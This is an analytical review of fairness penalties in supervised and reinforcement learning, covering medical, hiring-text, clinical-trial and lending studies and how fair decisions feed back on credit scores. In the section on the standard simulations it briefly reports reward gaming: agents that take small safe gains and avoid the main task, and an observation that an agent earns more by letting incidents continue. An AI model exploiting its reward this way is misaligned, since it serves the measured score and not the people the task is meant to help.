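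Yang and colleagues conclude that their reinforcement learner was the fairest overall, but on these averages it was about as fair as the adversarial network, a classifier trained so that a second network can't guess the patient's ethnicity from its output. The adversarial network also raised fewer false alarms, partly because it caught fewer infections (87%, compared with 90% for the reinforcement learner). Each false alarm can lead a hospital to isolate a patient and run more tests.

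Chance may have affected the ranking too. The results include no margins of error for the fairness figures. Judging by the published margins for sensitivity, Bedfordshire had only about 140 infected patients across all ethnic groups, so a few patients could change the ranking. The adversarial network's spread of true-positive rates was 0.072 at Birmingham and below 0.001 at Bedfordshire.

The results were clearer when the researchers tried to equalise error rates between hospitals, using a test set of 14,585 patients. The reinforcement learner had spreads of 0.010 and 0.040, compared with 0.022 and 0.045 for the adversarial network. Its AUROC was 0.879, compared with 0.900 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. On a third task, predicting how patients would leave intensive care, the reinforcement learner was at least as fair as every other method but scored 0.829,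 compared with 0.875 for XGBoost.

Yang and colleagues report that the program did not fully satisfy equalized odds in any of the three tasks. They suspect that the cause was unbalanced training data, in which most patients were white and most came from two of the four hospital trusts.

### Is reinforcement learning needed when the answers are known?

In the COVID-19 test, the supervised and reinforcement learners used different networks and different weights. Eshuijs and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by multiplying either the reward of a reinforcement learner or the loss of a supervised classifier by the same factors. They used 393,423 short biographies of people in 28 professions, labelled as men or women. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the shares of men and women whom the program classified correctly. They then took the root mean square of the 28 differences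 to get a single gap.

| How the factors are set | PPO accuracy | PPO gap | Supervised accuracy | Supervised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factors | 79.7% | 14.4 points | 81.0% | 16.4 points |
| By each gender's share of the profession | 79.2% | 8.5 points | 80.1% | 7.1 points |
| Minority raised, majority left at 1 | 78.8% | 8.4 points | 79.8% | 6.9 points |
| Majority lowered, minority left at 1 | 74.6% | 9.9 points | 79.3% | 7.9 points |
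| By the joint frequency of profession and gender | 45.8% | 10.5 points | 72.1% | 6.1 points |

PPO's results depended heavily on the choice of factors. With factors based on each gender's share of a profession, it lost half a point of accuracy and cut the gap by about 40%. With factors based on joint frequency, which also reflects how rare the profession is, its accuracy collapsed. The dataset has 64,820 male professors and 211 female DJs, so a correct guess about a female DJ brought a reward about 307 times as large as one about a male professor. Rewards that are mostly tiny and occasionally huge give an agent a very noisy signal. Eshuijs and colleagues also suspect that PPO learns badly from small rewards, which would explain why lowering the majority's rewards did more harm than raising the minority's.

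Supervised learning was more accurate and had a smaller gap with all four sets of factors. PPO took about three times as long to train as supervised learning, and a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the reward of each possible answer, took 57 times as long.

There is a simple reason to expect this. A supervised program is told the right profession for every biography. A reinforcement learner that guesses "dentist" learns only whether the guess was right, and if it was wrong, 27 professions remain. With two possible answers, a wrong guess reveals the right one, and the disadvantage should mostly disappear. The researchers' second dataset fits this explanation. The task was to label tweets as happy or sad, and the groups were users of African American and Standard American English. A simple linear reinforcement learner reached 75.3% accuracy with a gap of 10.4 points, against 75.5% and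 11.4 for supervised learning. (PPO was as accurate but had a gap of 14.4.)

PPO and DQN also never recognised two of the rarest professions. This makes their fairness scores look better than they should, because a program that identifies nobody in a profession has a gap of zero between men and women there. The linear method's factors, by contrast, overcorrected on the biographies, so it recognised male nurses better than female ones, although about 90% of the nurses were women.

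For a fixed dataset with recorded answers, reinforcement learning looks like a poor first choice, because the designer can put the same weights, or the penalty itself, into a supervised loss. *Differential Fairness* puts a penalty there, using a measure similar to KL. The measure, ε, is the largest absolute logarithm of the ratio between any two groups' rates of the same decision, whereas KL averages the logarithms. For the lender that approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other, ε is ln 2, or 0.693, and KL is 0.192. The penalty is λ times the amount by which ε exceeds a chosen limit. Training works better if the program first fits the data for a while without the penalty.

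Reinforcement learning has a better claim when the designer wants to optimise a measure that has no gradient, such as a gap in final yes-or-no decisions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off*, gave this job to an agent that never classifies anybody. Instead it receives the weights of a finished classifier and nudges each one up or down by a small step. Its reward is

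$$R=\lambda\bar F+(1-\lambda)\bar U,$$

where F̄ averages several measures of fairness and Ū several measures of accuracy, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (Because the two weights add up to 1, λ = 0.5 here corresponds to a penalty weight of 1 in the usual formula.) On six datasets with three kinds of classifier, Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 37.5% over four existing methods. Even so, supervised learning does much of the work, since the agent starts from a classifier already trained for accuracy.

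### Choosing sites for medical trials

Theodorou and colleagues reward the entropy H of the racial mix among enrolled patients. This is a KL penalty in disguise. With six racial groups and shares p₁ to p₆,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\sum_{k=1}^{6}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{1/6}=\ln 6-H(p).$$

Since ln 6 is a constant, adding λH to the reward has the same effect on the policy as subtracting λ times the KL divergence from an even mix. Of all the tests, this test comes closest to using a KL penalty in a reward, but it measures divergence from a fixed target rather than between two groups.

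The test used 4,392 trials that ran between 2016 and 2021. For each trial, the program chose five sites from a list of ten or twenty. With λ = 0, it missed 51% of the enrolment that the best five sites would have achieved. Doctor2Vec, an existing program that predicts enrolment, missed 53%, and random choice missed 62%. Neither program was very good at finding patients, and their margins of error overlap, so it is safer to treat their performance as equal.

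Theodorou and colleagues then trained the program with λ at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Raising λ increased racial diversity and reduced enrolment. At equal enrolment, the program reached up to 9% more entropy than an alternative that only penalised under-representation. Compared with choosing sites for enrolment alone, the program raised Hispanic enrolment by up to 14%, Black enrolment by up to 27% and Asian enrolment by up to 60%.

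An even mix may not be the right target. Under it, White, Hispanic, Black, Asian, "mixed" and "others" would each make up a sixth of the patients. The need to learn about small groups can justify enrolling more of them than their share of the population. It is a much weaker reason to enrol more people labelled "others", since a single estimate for such a varied category wouldn't mean much.

In one of the paper's examples, a multiple sclerosis trial picked at random, patients at Doctor2Vec's five sites were 18.1% Black and 15.8% Hispanic. The paper gives the US population shares as 13.4% and 18.1%. The entropy-trained program chose sites with 26.2% Black and 15.5% Hispanic patients, so both groups moved further from their population shares. Entropy still rose from 1.240 to 1.362, and the KL divergence from an even mix fell from 0.552 to 0.430. A penalty for departing from the population's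 mix, or from the mix of people who have the disease, could easily have favoured the original sites.

Entropy also depends only on each group's share of patients, while the precision of an estimate depends on how many people from the group enrol. The published shares match a selection of Tacoma, Fort Lauderdale, San Antonio, Oklahoma City and Cleveland, with 61 patients in total. Cleveland had eight patients, of whom three or four would be Black, and Birmingham, Alabama, had 23, of whom about six would be Black. Replacing Cleveland with Birmingham would have added 15 patients and increased the numbers of Black and Hispanic patients. But it would also have added many White patients, and we calculate that entropy would have fallen to 1.256. When λ is above about 1.25, the selection with Cleveland gets the higher reward. A designer who wants precise estimates for each group could instead reward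 the number of patients from each group, with diminishing returns as the number grows.

All these figures come from past trials. When a trial had too few sites on record, the researchers filled the list with random sites and assumed these would have enrolled nobody, though some might have enrolled many people.

### Treating high blood pressure

In *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero simulated ten years of treatment for high blood pressure. Each year, a policy prescribes zero to five drugs, at half or standard dose. Its reward is the patient's quality of life minus the burden of taking the drugs, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years in perfect health would score 10. The researchers sorted patients by their risk of heart attacks and strokes into three groups they call resilient, neutral and vulnerable. The resilient group was mostly younger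 White women with normal blood pressure. The vulnerable group was older, had high blood pressure and included many Black men.

Unlike the lender's penalty, this one compares the results patients can expect rather than the treatments they receive, and it is part of the loss. The algorithm, C51, predicts the probability distribution of a patient's future QALYs instead of the average. Chen and Marrero add to C51's usual loss λ times the cross-entropy between the distributions for a typical resilient patient and a typical vulnerable one.

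| Policy | Vulnerable | Neutral | Resilient | Average return | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51, λ = 0 | 5.11 | 7.93 | 9.74 | 7.59 | 3.09 |
| λ = 0.1 | 5.29 | 8.01 | 9.18 | 7.49 | 2.59 |
| λ = 0.25 | 5.56 | 7.66 | 9.01 | 7.41 | 2.30 |
| λ = 0.5 | 5.84 | 7.54 | 8.40 | 7.26 | 1.71 |
| λ = 0.75 | 6.19 | 7.34 | 8.01 | 7.18 | 1.21 |
| Q-learning, no penalty | 5.32 | 7.50 | 9.24 | 7.35 | 2.61 |
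| Clinical guidelines | 3.83 | 4.51 | 5.41 | 4.58 | 1.05 |

The disparity is the average difference between pairs of groups. With three groups, it equals two thirds of the difference between the best and worst groups, so the neutral group has no effect on it.

Raising λ from 0 to 0.75 cut the disparity by 61% and the average return by 5%. The vulnerable group gained 1.08 QALYs but the resilient group lost 1.73, so most of the narrowing came from worse results for the healthiest patients. The 5% fall in the average doesn't show this exchange, and whether it is acceptable is a moral question.

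The clinical guidelines had the smallest disparity in the table but also the lowest return for every group. This is an extreme case of levelling down, and it shows why low disparity alone is a poor reason to choose a policy. The figures are hard to believe, however. Guidelines would prescribe little or nothing to most young women with normal blood pressure, yet in the simulation such patients lost more than four of their ten years under the guidelines and almost none under C51. The simulation, or the way it applied the guidelines, may be wrong, so I would put little weight on the claim that the new policies beat current practice.

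There is also a puzzle about how the penalty works at all. The loss in the published algorithm is

$$L=-\sum_d D^{j}_d\ln P^{j}_d\;-\;\lambda\sum_d D^{1}_d\ln D^{K}_d.$$

Here P is the network's prediction for the current patient j, and each D is a target distribution, which the program builds from one year's reward and the network's prediction for the following year. The superscripts 1 and K stand for the resilient and vulnerable groups. Standard versions of C51 treat targets as fixed numbers when they calculate the gradient. The first sum still trains the network because it contains P, but the second contains only targets, so its gradient is zero and λ should not affect training.

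The results change steadily with λ, so the code that produced them probably let the gradient pass through the targets. If so, the penalty rewards the network for predicting similar futures for the two groups. The network can do this by prescribing differently or by predicting less accurately. If it underestimates how much resilient patients benefit from treatment, it might then treat them badly. This would be consistent with the resilient group's losses, although the paper includes no test of this. Cross-entropy also falls when the predicted distributions become narrower, even if they don't become more alike.

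The size of the effect at small weights is also uncertain. Q-learning, an older algorithm with no fairness term, had a disparity of 2.61, almost the same as the penalised algorithm's at λ = 0.1. The table has no margins of error, so the improvement from 3.09 to 2.59 could reflect ordinary variation between training methods. The larger reductions at λ = 0.5 and 0.75 are harder to attribute to such variation.

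### Choosing inputs for a credit model

The 2025 study of credit default, *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection*, includes a penalty in the reward but does not compare groups. Using data on 742,935 loans, its agent chooses which of 158 variables a model may use to predict default. The agent earns the model's AUROC plus bonuses for including variables such as income. It loses 8 points for each sensitive variable, such as age or sex, and a smaller amount for each variable linked to one. For example, suppose a model used age, education and income, where education was at a distance of 1.5 from age and income was unconnected. Its bias score would be 10, because age adds 8, education adds 3/1.5 = 2, and income adds nothing.

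AUROC can't exceed 1, so a penalty of 8 effectively bans sensitive variables. The study finds that its model was more accurate and less biased than a random forest and a logistic regression. But it measures bias with the score that the agent was trained to reduce and the other models ignored, so the result is close to circular. The study doesn't report approval or error rates for men and women, or for any other groups. One of the variables the agent chose is a rating of the borrower's region, which could stand in for race.

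Accuracy may not have contributed much to the reward either. Late in training, the agent's reward per episode was between 30 and 45. An episode has several steps, but AUROC adds at most 1 at each, so the bonuses could have made up most of the total. The printed formula adds the penalty for linked variables, but the accompanying algorithm subtracts it. The formula is presumably a misprint, but anyone who copied it would reward the agent for choosing proxies.

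### Newer medical tests

The largest recent test adjusts the advantage. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, trained models that look at medical images and write out a diagnosis. Their seven datasets include X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, ultrasound and photographs of skin. They started from GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each question and the advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the others. They then divided the advantage by

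$$T=\sqrt{N}\,\bar r,$$

where N is the number of cases from the patient's group and r̄ is the group's average reward. (They apply a similar factor to each type of image.) Small groups therefore count for more, and so do groups for which the model does badly. If one group is a hundred times larger than another and the model does equally well on both, the small group's share of the training signal rises from 1% to 9%. As the model improves on the small group, r̄ rises and the extra weight shrinks.

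With one base model, the method cut the largest difference between groups' F1 scores by 42.7% and the standard deviation across groups by 43.9%, both relative to GRPO. F1 combines the share of diseases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. However, GRPO was a weak baseline on these measures. RLOO, a rival algorithm with no fairness adjustment, had a standard deviation of 0.0360, compared with 0.0467 for GRPO. The method's standard deviation was about 27% lower than RLOO's.

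The method also fails to solve a problem that Dai and colleagues criticise in GRPO, which learns nothing from a case when all of the model's answers are wrong. They note that the hardest minority cases are often like this. The advantage in such a case is zero, and dividing it by T leaves it at zero, so the extra weight helps only with cases that the model sometimes gets right.

Two other projects remove the influence of a sensitive attribute from the data before training, so they have no penalty weight to set. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) aims for decisions that would be the same if the patient's sex, age or ethnicity were different. It used 12 weeks of records from 207 patients at risk of misusing opioids. A policy that used all the data, including the sensitive attributes, usually had the best estimated results and was the least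 fair. It gave more treatment to patients who were younger, more educated, male or non-Hispanic. A policy that chose at random was perfectly fair, because its choices didn't depend on the patient, but it produced worse results. The new method fell short of perfect fairness, which the paper attributes mainly to errors in estimating what would have happened to each patient under a different attribute. Only a fifth of the patients, about 41 people, were available for checking the policies.

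*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* scored a similar method on demographic parity, a condition the method wasn't designed to meet. In simulations with training data from 100 to 2,000 people, the method came closer to parity than every other method except random choice. Nobody has compared either method with a KL penalty, so it is unclear which would lose less accuracy at the same level of fairness.

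In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with no fairness term in its reward. The agent suggested the next step for patients with complex needs, such as help with housing or with managing diabetes, and was rewarded for preventing emergency visits and hospital stays. In a simulation based on the records of 3,175 patients, the share of patients with such an event fell from 58% to 46%. The largest difference in error rates between racial and ethnic groups also fell, from 8.9% to 5.6%, and the difference between men and women fell from 5.3% to 3.8%.

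So disparities can shrink simply because decisions improve, and a test of a fairness penalty needs to include a well-trained policy without the penalty as a comparison. These figures are unreliable, though, because the maximum difference between groups is mostly noise when one group is very small. The test set had 318 patients, and only 1% of the people in the study were Asian, which would leave about three Asian patients in the test.

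### Has anyone deployed such a system?

These studies all used past records or simulations, and none reports a system in use. The COVID-19 program was tested on patients whose diagnoses were already known, and the blood-pressure policies were never used to treat patients. No other public documentation of a deployed decision system with a fairness penalty in its reward has turned up.

Some of this work comes from companies that could put it into practice. One of the researchers on the trial-site program works for IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and supplied the data. Waymark, a company that provides care to Medicaid patients, produced the study of acute care. Its researchers also wrote *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the penalty with a separate safety threshold for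 each group. That method improved fairness while keeping the estimated benefit to patients similar, but this evidence also comes from past records. Companies seldom publish the reward functions of their products, so such a system may be in use without any public record.

The lack of documented use is also consistent with the state of the research. In 2024, Reuel and Ma described research on fairness in reinforcement learning as nascent and noted that most work on fairness concerned one-off classification, for which a company can use a supervised loss instead of a reward function.

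## What happens when decisions change the people they are made about?

A lender's decisions today can change the applications it receives next year. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, while a rejected applicant gets no chance to build a score by repaying. Tests on fixed records miss these effects because the records stay the same whatever the program decides.

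Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied one round of this feedback. In their simulation a repaid loan adds 75 points to a credit score and a default removes 150. An applicant who would repay with probability ρ can therefore expect a loan to change their score by

$$75\rho-150(1-\rho)=225\rho-150$$

points, which is positive only when ρ is above two thirds. A refusal leaves the score as it was. (In reality a refusal may lower it slightly, but far less than a default does.)

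The lender has a different break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on applicants whose probability of repaying exceeds 0.8. It will turn away someone with a probability of 0.7, although the loan would raise that person's score by 7.5 points on average. The 1-or-0 accuracy reward errs in the opposite direction, because it is maximised by approving everyone above 0.5, including people whose scores will fall on average if they get a loan.

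### How equal approval rates can lower credit scores

Liu and colleagues classify policies by whether a group's average score improves, stagnates or declines. Suppose the lender approves people from the highest score down. As it approves more of a group, the average change in score rises as long as the last person approved is more than two-thirds likely to repay. After that the average change falls, and it is negative beyond an approval rate that Liu and colleagues call the harm threshold.

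The lender with perfect foresight makes this easy to calculate. Without a penalty it approves the 30% of group 1 who would repay, so the group's average score rises by 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 points. Every further approval goes to someone who will default. If the lender approves a share q of group 1, the average change is 22.5 − 150(q − 0.3), which reaches zero at q = 45%. Applying this to the approval rates that a KL penalty produced earlier gives:

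| λ | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Average score change, group 0 | Average score change, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or less | 60.0% | 30.0% | +45.0 | +22.5 |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 36.8% | +45.0 | +12.4 |
| 1 | 58.3% | 45.9% | +43.7 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 54.2% | 47.9% | +40.6 | −4.4 |
| No limit | 50.0% | 50.0% | +37.5 | −7.5 |

The penalty makes decisions more equal between the groups but widens the gap in their credit scores. Group 0's lead in average score grows by 22.5 points in one round without the penalty, and by about 45 with λ at 1 or above.

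Perfect foresight makes this an extreme case, since a real lender would first extend loans to people who might well repay. Liu and colleagues therefore ask when the harm occurs. They assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, a lender that only maximises profit never causes a decline, because every loan it makes helps the borrower on average. If the lender must also approve both groups at the same rate, all three outcomes are possible.

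The size of the disadvantaged group matters a great deal. A lender that maximises profit under equal approval rates keeps lending until

$$g_A u_A+g_B u_B=0,$$

where g is each group's share of the population and u is the expected profit on the last applicant it approves in that group. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 4, and the last applicant from the better-off group B has a 90% chance of repaying, which gives an expected profit of 0.5. If the groups are equally large, the lender will accept an expected loss of 0.5 on the last applicant from group A. That person has a 70% chance of repaying and gains 7.5 points on average. If group A makes up only 18% of the population, the lender will accept a loss of 2.28. The last applicant then has a 34% chance of repaying and loses 72.5 points on average. Overlending to a small group costs the lender little, so a small minority faces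 the greatest risk from a rule meant to protect it.

Equal opportunity can cause a decline in the same way. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, which happens when the profit-maximising lender already approves a larger share of repayers in group A than in group B, as it might if group A contained a few excellent applicants and many poor ones. Liu and colleagues found settings where demographic parity harms the group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse is true. They also proved that if the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted downwards, then under mild conditions there are group sizes for which demographic parity causes a decline and equal opportunity does not.

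These findings apply to penalties as well as strict rules. Liu and colleagues also analysed a lender that maximises profit minus λ times a convex function of the difference in approval rates. As λ grows, the lender's policy moves from the profit-maximising one towards exactly equal approval rates. With uncertain applicants, a small λ can therefore help a group because the lender approves people between the two break-even points of 0.67 and 0.8. A large λ harms the same group because the lender also approves people below 0.67.

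"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tests whether fairness rules can harm the group they are meant to help, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to compare Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as maximising profit did. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither rule lowered the average score, because the lender approved too few people to reach the approval rate at which it would start to fall.

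The scores and repayment rates were real, but the gains of 75 points and losses of 150 were assumptions. The simulation shows that equal approval rates can do harm under plausible conditions, but it gives little evidence of how often they do. Liu and colleagues also find that the risk is smaller if the lender underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays. Such a lender already approves too few people in that group, so a rule that raises approvals is more likely to help.

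### The three standard simulations

One round of lending is simple enough for algebra, but years of it are not. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, argued that researchers should study such feedback by simulation, and found that rules which are fair in a single round can conflict with fairness in the long run. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes their simulations as toy examples and notes that the software is open source. Two of them, together with a disease simulation published in 2019, have become the usual tests for reinforcement learning:

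| Simulation | What the agent decides | What its decisions change | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Whether to approve each applicant | Credit scores in the applicant's group | Share of would-be repayers approved |
| Attention allocation | How to divide 6 units of attention among 5 sites | How often incidents happen at each site | Share of incidents discovered |
| Disease control | Whom to vaccinate, one person per step | Who can catch and spread the infection | Vaccinations per new infection |

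In the lending simulation, applicants from two groups arrive one at a time with credit scores from 1 to 7. One group starts with a lower average score. The bank's reward is the change in its cash. When a borrower repays a loan, part of the borrower's group moves to a higher score. The simulator also has data on whether each rejected applicant would have repaid.

In attention allocation, an agent divides units of attention among sites, such as neighbourhoods, to discover incidents, such as crimes or safety violations. The number of incidents at each site is random, and each unit of attention can discover one incident. Each unit also lowers the site's incident rate by 0.1, while the rate at a site that receives no attention rises by 0.1. The agent's reward increases by 1 for each incident it discovers and decreases by 0.25 for each one it misses.

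The disease spreads through a small social network of karate club members, starting with the best-connected person. At each step, an infected person has a 50% chance of infecting each susceptible neighbour. To form the groups, an algorithm splits the network into two communities by cutting the connections that link its parts. The reward is the share of people who are not infected.

### A penalty in the reward, the advantage or a constraint

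Yu and colleagues, whose formula for the advantage appeared earlier, used these simulations to compare four agents. G-PPO maximises the original reward and ignores fairness. R-PPO puts a penalty in the reward:

$$r'_t=r_t-\zeta\,\max(0,\ \Delta_t-\omega).$$

Here Δ is the gap between groups over all decisions so far, ω is a tolerated gap and ζ is the penalty weight. A-PPO leaves the reward alone and puts the fairness terms in the advantage. The fourth agent uses constrained policy optimization (CPO), an existing algorithm that solves

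$$\max_\pi\ E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_t\Big]\le\delta,$$

where C is the cost of each violation and δ is a limit on the total. None of the four uses KL to compare groups. R-PPO comes closest to the absolute-gap penalty, except that it ignores gaps below ω.

Yu and colleagues object to putting the penalty in the reward for two reasons. A designer has to decide in advance how much performance to trade for a given gain in fairness, and critics can then challenge any decision by challenging that choice. An agent may also exploit the combined reward, for example by collecting small safe gains and never attempting the main task because it might incur a penalty. They think constraints avoid these problems but have drawbacks that outweigh this benefit, since compliance is guaranteed in theory only on average and after unlimited training. In the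 attention task, their PPO agents trained two to three times faster than CPO agents.

The results, mostly published as graphs, gave A-PPO a clear advantage over R-PPO in only one setting:

- In the basic attention task, A-PPO and R-PPO earned about the same reward and were about equally fair. Both earned more than a simple hand-written rule that sends each unit of attention to the site most likely to have an incident.
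- With ten sites instead of five, A-PPO earned much more than R-PPO and was fairer. CPO was as fair as A-PPO and at first earned more. The hand-written rule let incidents grow out of control.
- In lending, A-PPO was slightly better than R-PPO. A hand-written rule for equal opportunity was the fairest, but it had access to the true repayment probabilities, which the learning agents did not. CPO was fair and failed to make a profit.
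- In disease control, A-PPO and R-PPO were equally fair, and R-PPO earned a slightly higher reward. CPO was also among the fairest agents but had the worst reward.

A-PPO and R-PPO both made more profit in the lending task than G-PPO, which was trained to maximise only profit. G-PPO was therefore probably below the trade-off frontier, so its lower profit doesn't show that fairness can be achieved without giving up profit. It made fewer loans than the other agents, and the fairness terms may have helped them by pushing them to lend more.

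In the basic version of the attention task, CPO did badly because it drove the incident rates to zero early on, which left it nothing to discover and so no reward to earn. If the incidents are crimes or accidents, this is the best possible result, but an agent earns more reward by letting some of them continue so that it can find them. The comparison between agents is still a valid test of optimisation, but it doesn't show that CPO would serve a city worse.

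A-PPO's weights are no easier to justify than a penalty weight of 2 in the reward. In the attention task, Yu and colleagues gave the original advantage a weight of 0.05 and the two fairness terms weights of 0.32 and 0.63. In lending the three weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and in disease control they were 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. The A-PPO weights are also harder to explain to a regulator, because an advantage is an internal estimate, while a reward is measured in something like money or infections.

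### Counting benefits over the whole run

Xu and colleagues objected that R-PPO adds a penalty for past decisions to the current reward, and that A-PPO accounts only for whether the next step will widen the gap. A decision can also affect the gap much later by changing who applies and who qualifies. Their own agent, ELBERT-PO, uses PPO with an advantage that estimates these long-run effects for each group.

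Xu and colleagues also changed the definition of long-term fairness. Some earlier work added up the gaps between groups at each step, while ELBERT-PO compares the groups' benefit rates (total supply divided by total demand). A step-by-step measure gives people different weights depending on when they apply. If 100 members of a group apply in one round and a single member applies in the next, approving one person changes the group's approval rate by 1 percentage point in the first round and by 100 in the second. A bank that minimises the sum of the gaps therefore has a reason to favour people who apply in rounds with few applicants. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination.

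Their training objective does not remove it completely, because the totals use a discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.99, an approval that comes 100 steps later counts only 37% as much. The final comparison of agents used undiscounted totals.

With more than two groups, ELBERT-PO compares the best-off group with the worst-off. Using the exact maximum and minimum would give a training signal for only two groups at a time, so Xu and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations:

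$$b_{\text{soft}}=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_g e^{\beta z_g}+\frac1\beta\ln\sum_g e^{-\beta z_g},$$

where z is a group's benefit rate. This is never below the true gap and exceeds it by at most 2 ln M/β for M groups. With five sites and β = 20, the excess can be as large as 0.16, even when all the rates are equal. That sounds serious for an agent trying to achieve gaps of a few hundredths, but at exact equality the formula's gradient is zero, so the excess doesn't push the agent away from it.

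Xu and colleagues first ran the agents on the original attention and disease tasks, where the agents differed little. Even G-PPO had a gap of only about 0.05 in attention allocation, so there was hardly any unfairness to remove. This also limits what we can learn from the basic attention test of Yu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues then made both tasks harder. In the disease task, people who recovered could now become susceptible again, with a probability of 0.2 at each step. In the attention task, the agent had 30 units to distribute, and ignored sites deteriorated much faster than attention improved them. The reward now counted only missed incidents, so an agent could no longer gain by letting incidents happen.

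| Task | ELBERT-PO's final gap | Comparison with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.02 | 87.5% below G-PPO; more than 75% below R-PPO and A-PPO |
| Disease control, harder | 0.01 | R-PPO had the same gap but a much lower reward; A-PPO had a larger gap |
| Attention, harder | Lowest of the four | Also the highest reward |

The lending figures imply gaps of about 0.16 for G-PPO and more than 0.08 for A-PPO and R-PPO. In disease control, ELBERT-PO also received as much reward as G-PPO, so reducing the gap there did not measurably lower its reward.

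These are good results, but part of the difference may come from tuning. When Xu and colleagues made the tasks harder, they raised ELBERT-PO's penalty weight from 10 to 50 in disease control and from 50 to 20,000 in attention allocation. R-PPO's weight stayed at 0.1 in the first and went from 10 to 20 in the second. The new task and reward may have justified a large change for ELBERT-PO, since the two penalties have different units. But a comparison at one weight per agent can't tell us whether R-PPO would have done as well with a larger one. A sweep over weights for every agent would have answered this. (An appendix also prints R-PPO's penalty with a plus sign, which would reward unfairness. The main text subtracts it, and R-PPO's small gap in disease control suggests that the code did too.)

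Xu and colleagues varied the weight on the fairness penalty for their own agent. A larger weight raised the reward in lending, lowered it in disease control, and made no difference in the original attention task. Very large weights sometimes widened the gap between groups again, perhaps because training became unstable. So whether there is a trade-off between fairness and reward depends on the task, at least for the policies that training finds in practice.

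How the gap closed matters as well. In the lending task, ELBERT-PO approved more qualified people from the disadvantaged group, and the number of qualified people in that group fell slightly. Both changes raise the ratio of approvals to qualified applicants, but nobody would want the second. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure takes no account of the size of the demand. They suggest adding a reward for keeping it up:

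$$J=\text{reward}-\alpha\,(\text{gap})^2+\zeta\,D_1,$$

where D₁ is the disadvantaged group's total demand. For lending this would reward the agent for having more qualified applicants in group 1. They considered the fall in their tests too mild to need it, and did not include the term in the main comparison.

### Can a fairer lender earn more later?

The example with perfect foresight makes feedback look like an argument against fairness penalties. It can also work in their favour, because an applicant who repays a first loan becomes a better customer. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a lender that chose a small fairness weight would have done better with a larger one. Their lender minimises

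$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness}$$

on its current applicants. They computed the best cut-offs for 200 values of λ, let each policy change the credit scores of 500,000 simulated applicants, and measured its loss and unfairness again on the changed population. In some cases a larger λ left the lender no worse off and the decisions no less fair, and improved at least one of the two. The smaller λ was then a mistake for everyone, although it had looked like a reasonable compromise beforehand.

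Suppose rejecting someone costs the lender nothing. Lending to an applicant at the break-even point then brings no expected profit or loss. If that person repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. Lending to people just below the break-even point therefore costs almost nothing now and brings in better customers later. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, when a repaid loan raises scores, some range of small weights on the fairness penalty is always worse than a larger weight. The proof assumes that the designer measures unfairness by the worse-off group's losses, such as its rejection rate.

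The test used the same American credit data as Liu and colleagues. A default lowered an applicant's credit score by 150 points, and a rejection lowered it by 50. The lender lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan.

| Score gain from repaying | Weights that a larger weight beats | Cut-off for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
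| 75 points | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 points | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

Without a fairness term, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants hardly moved in any of these cases. A λ of 0.27 here corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.37 in the usual formula.

The result doesn't carry over to a penalty on the gap between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues repeated the middle case with the absolute gap in rejection rates, which is the same as the gap in approval rates. A lender can close this gap by rejecting more people from the better-off group, and this one did. As λ approached 0.4, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants were 88% of the population, so the profit lost on them exceeded the profit gained from lending to more Black applicants. The lender's later loss was lowest with no penalty. KL also falls when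 the lender rejects more people from the better-off group, so it has the same weakness. A designer who wants the later gains would do better to penalise the worse-off group's rejections directly.

The accuracy reward fares badly here too. Consider someone with a 50% chance of repaying. Whatever the lender decides, it will be wrong half the time. If it approves a loan and the person defaults, their score may fall so far that their chance of repaying another loan is only 20%. The lender can now reject them and be right 80% of the time. For a lender with equal error costs, Valdrighi and colleagues' formula puts the later gain in accuracy from approving someone at the break-even point at

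$$\tfrac12(\rho^+-\rho^-),$$

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the chances of repaying after a repaid loan and after a default, and a rejection changes nothing. The gain depends only on how far apart the two chances are. If repaying leaves the chance at 50% and defaulting lowers it to 20%, the lender gains 0.15, although the borrower can only lose.

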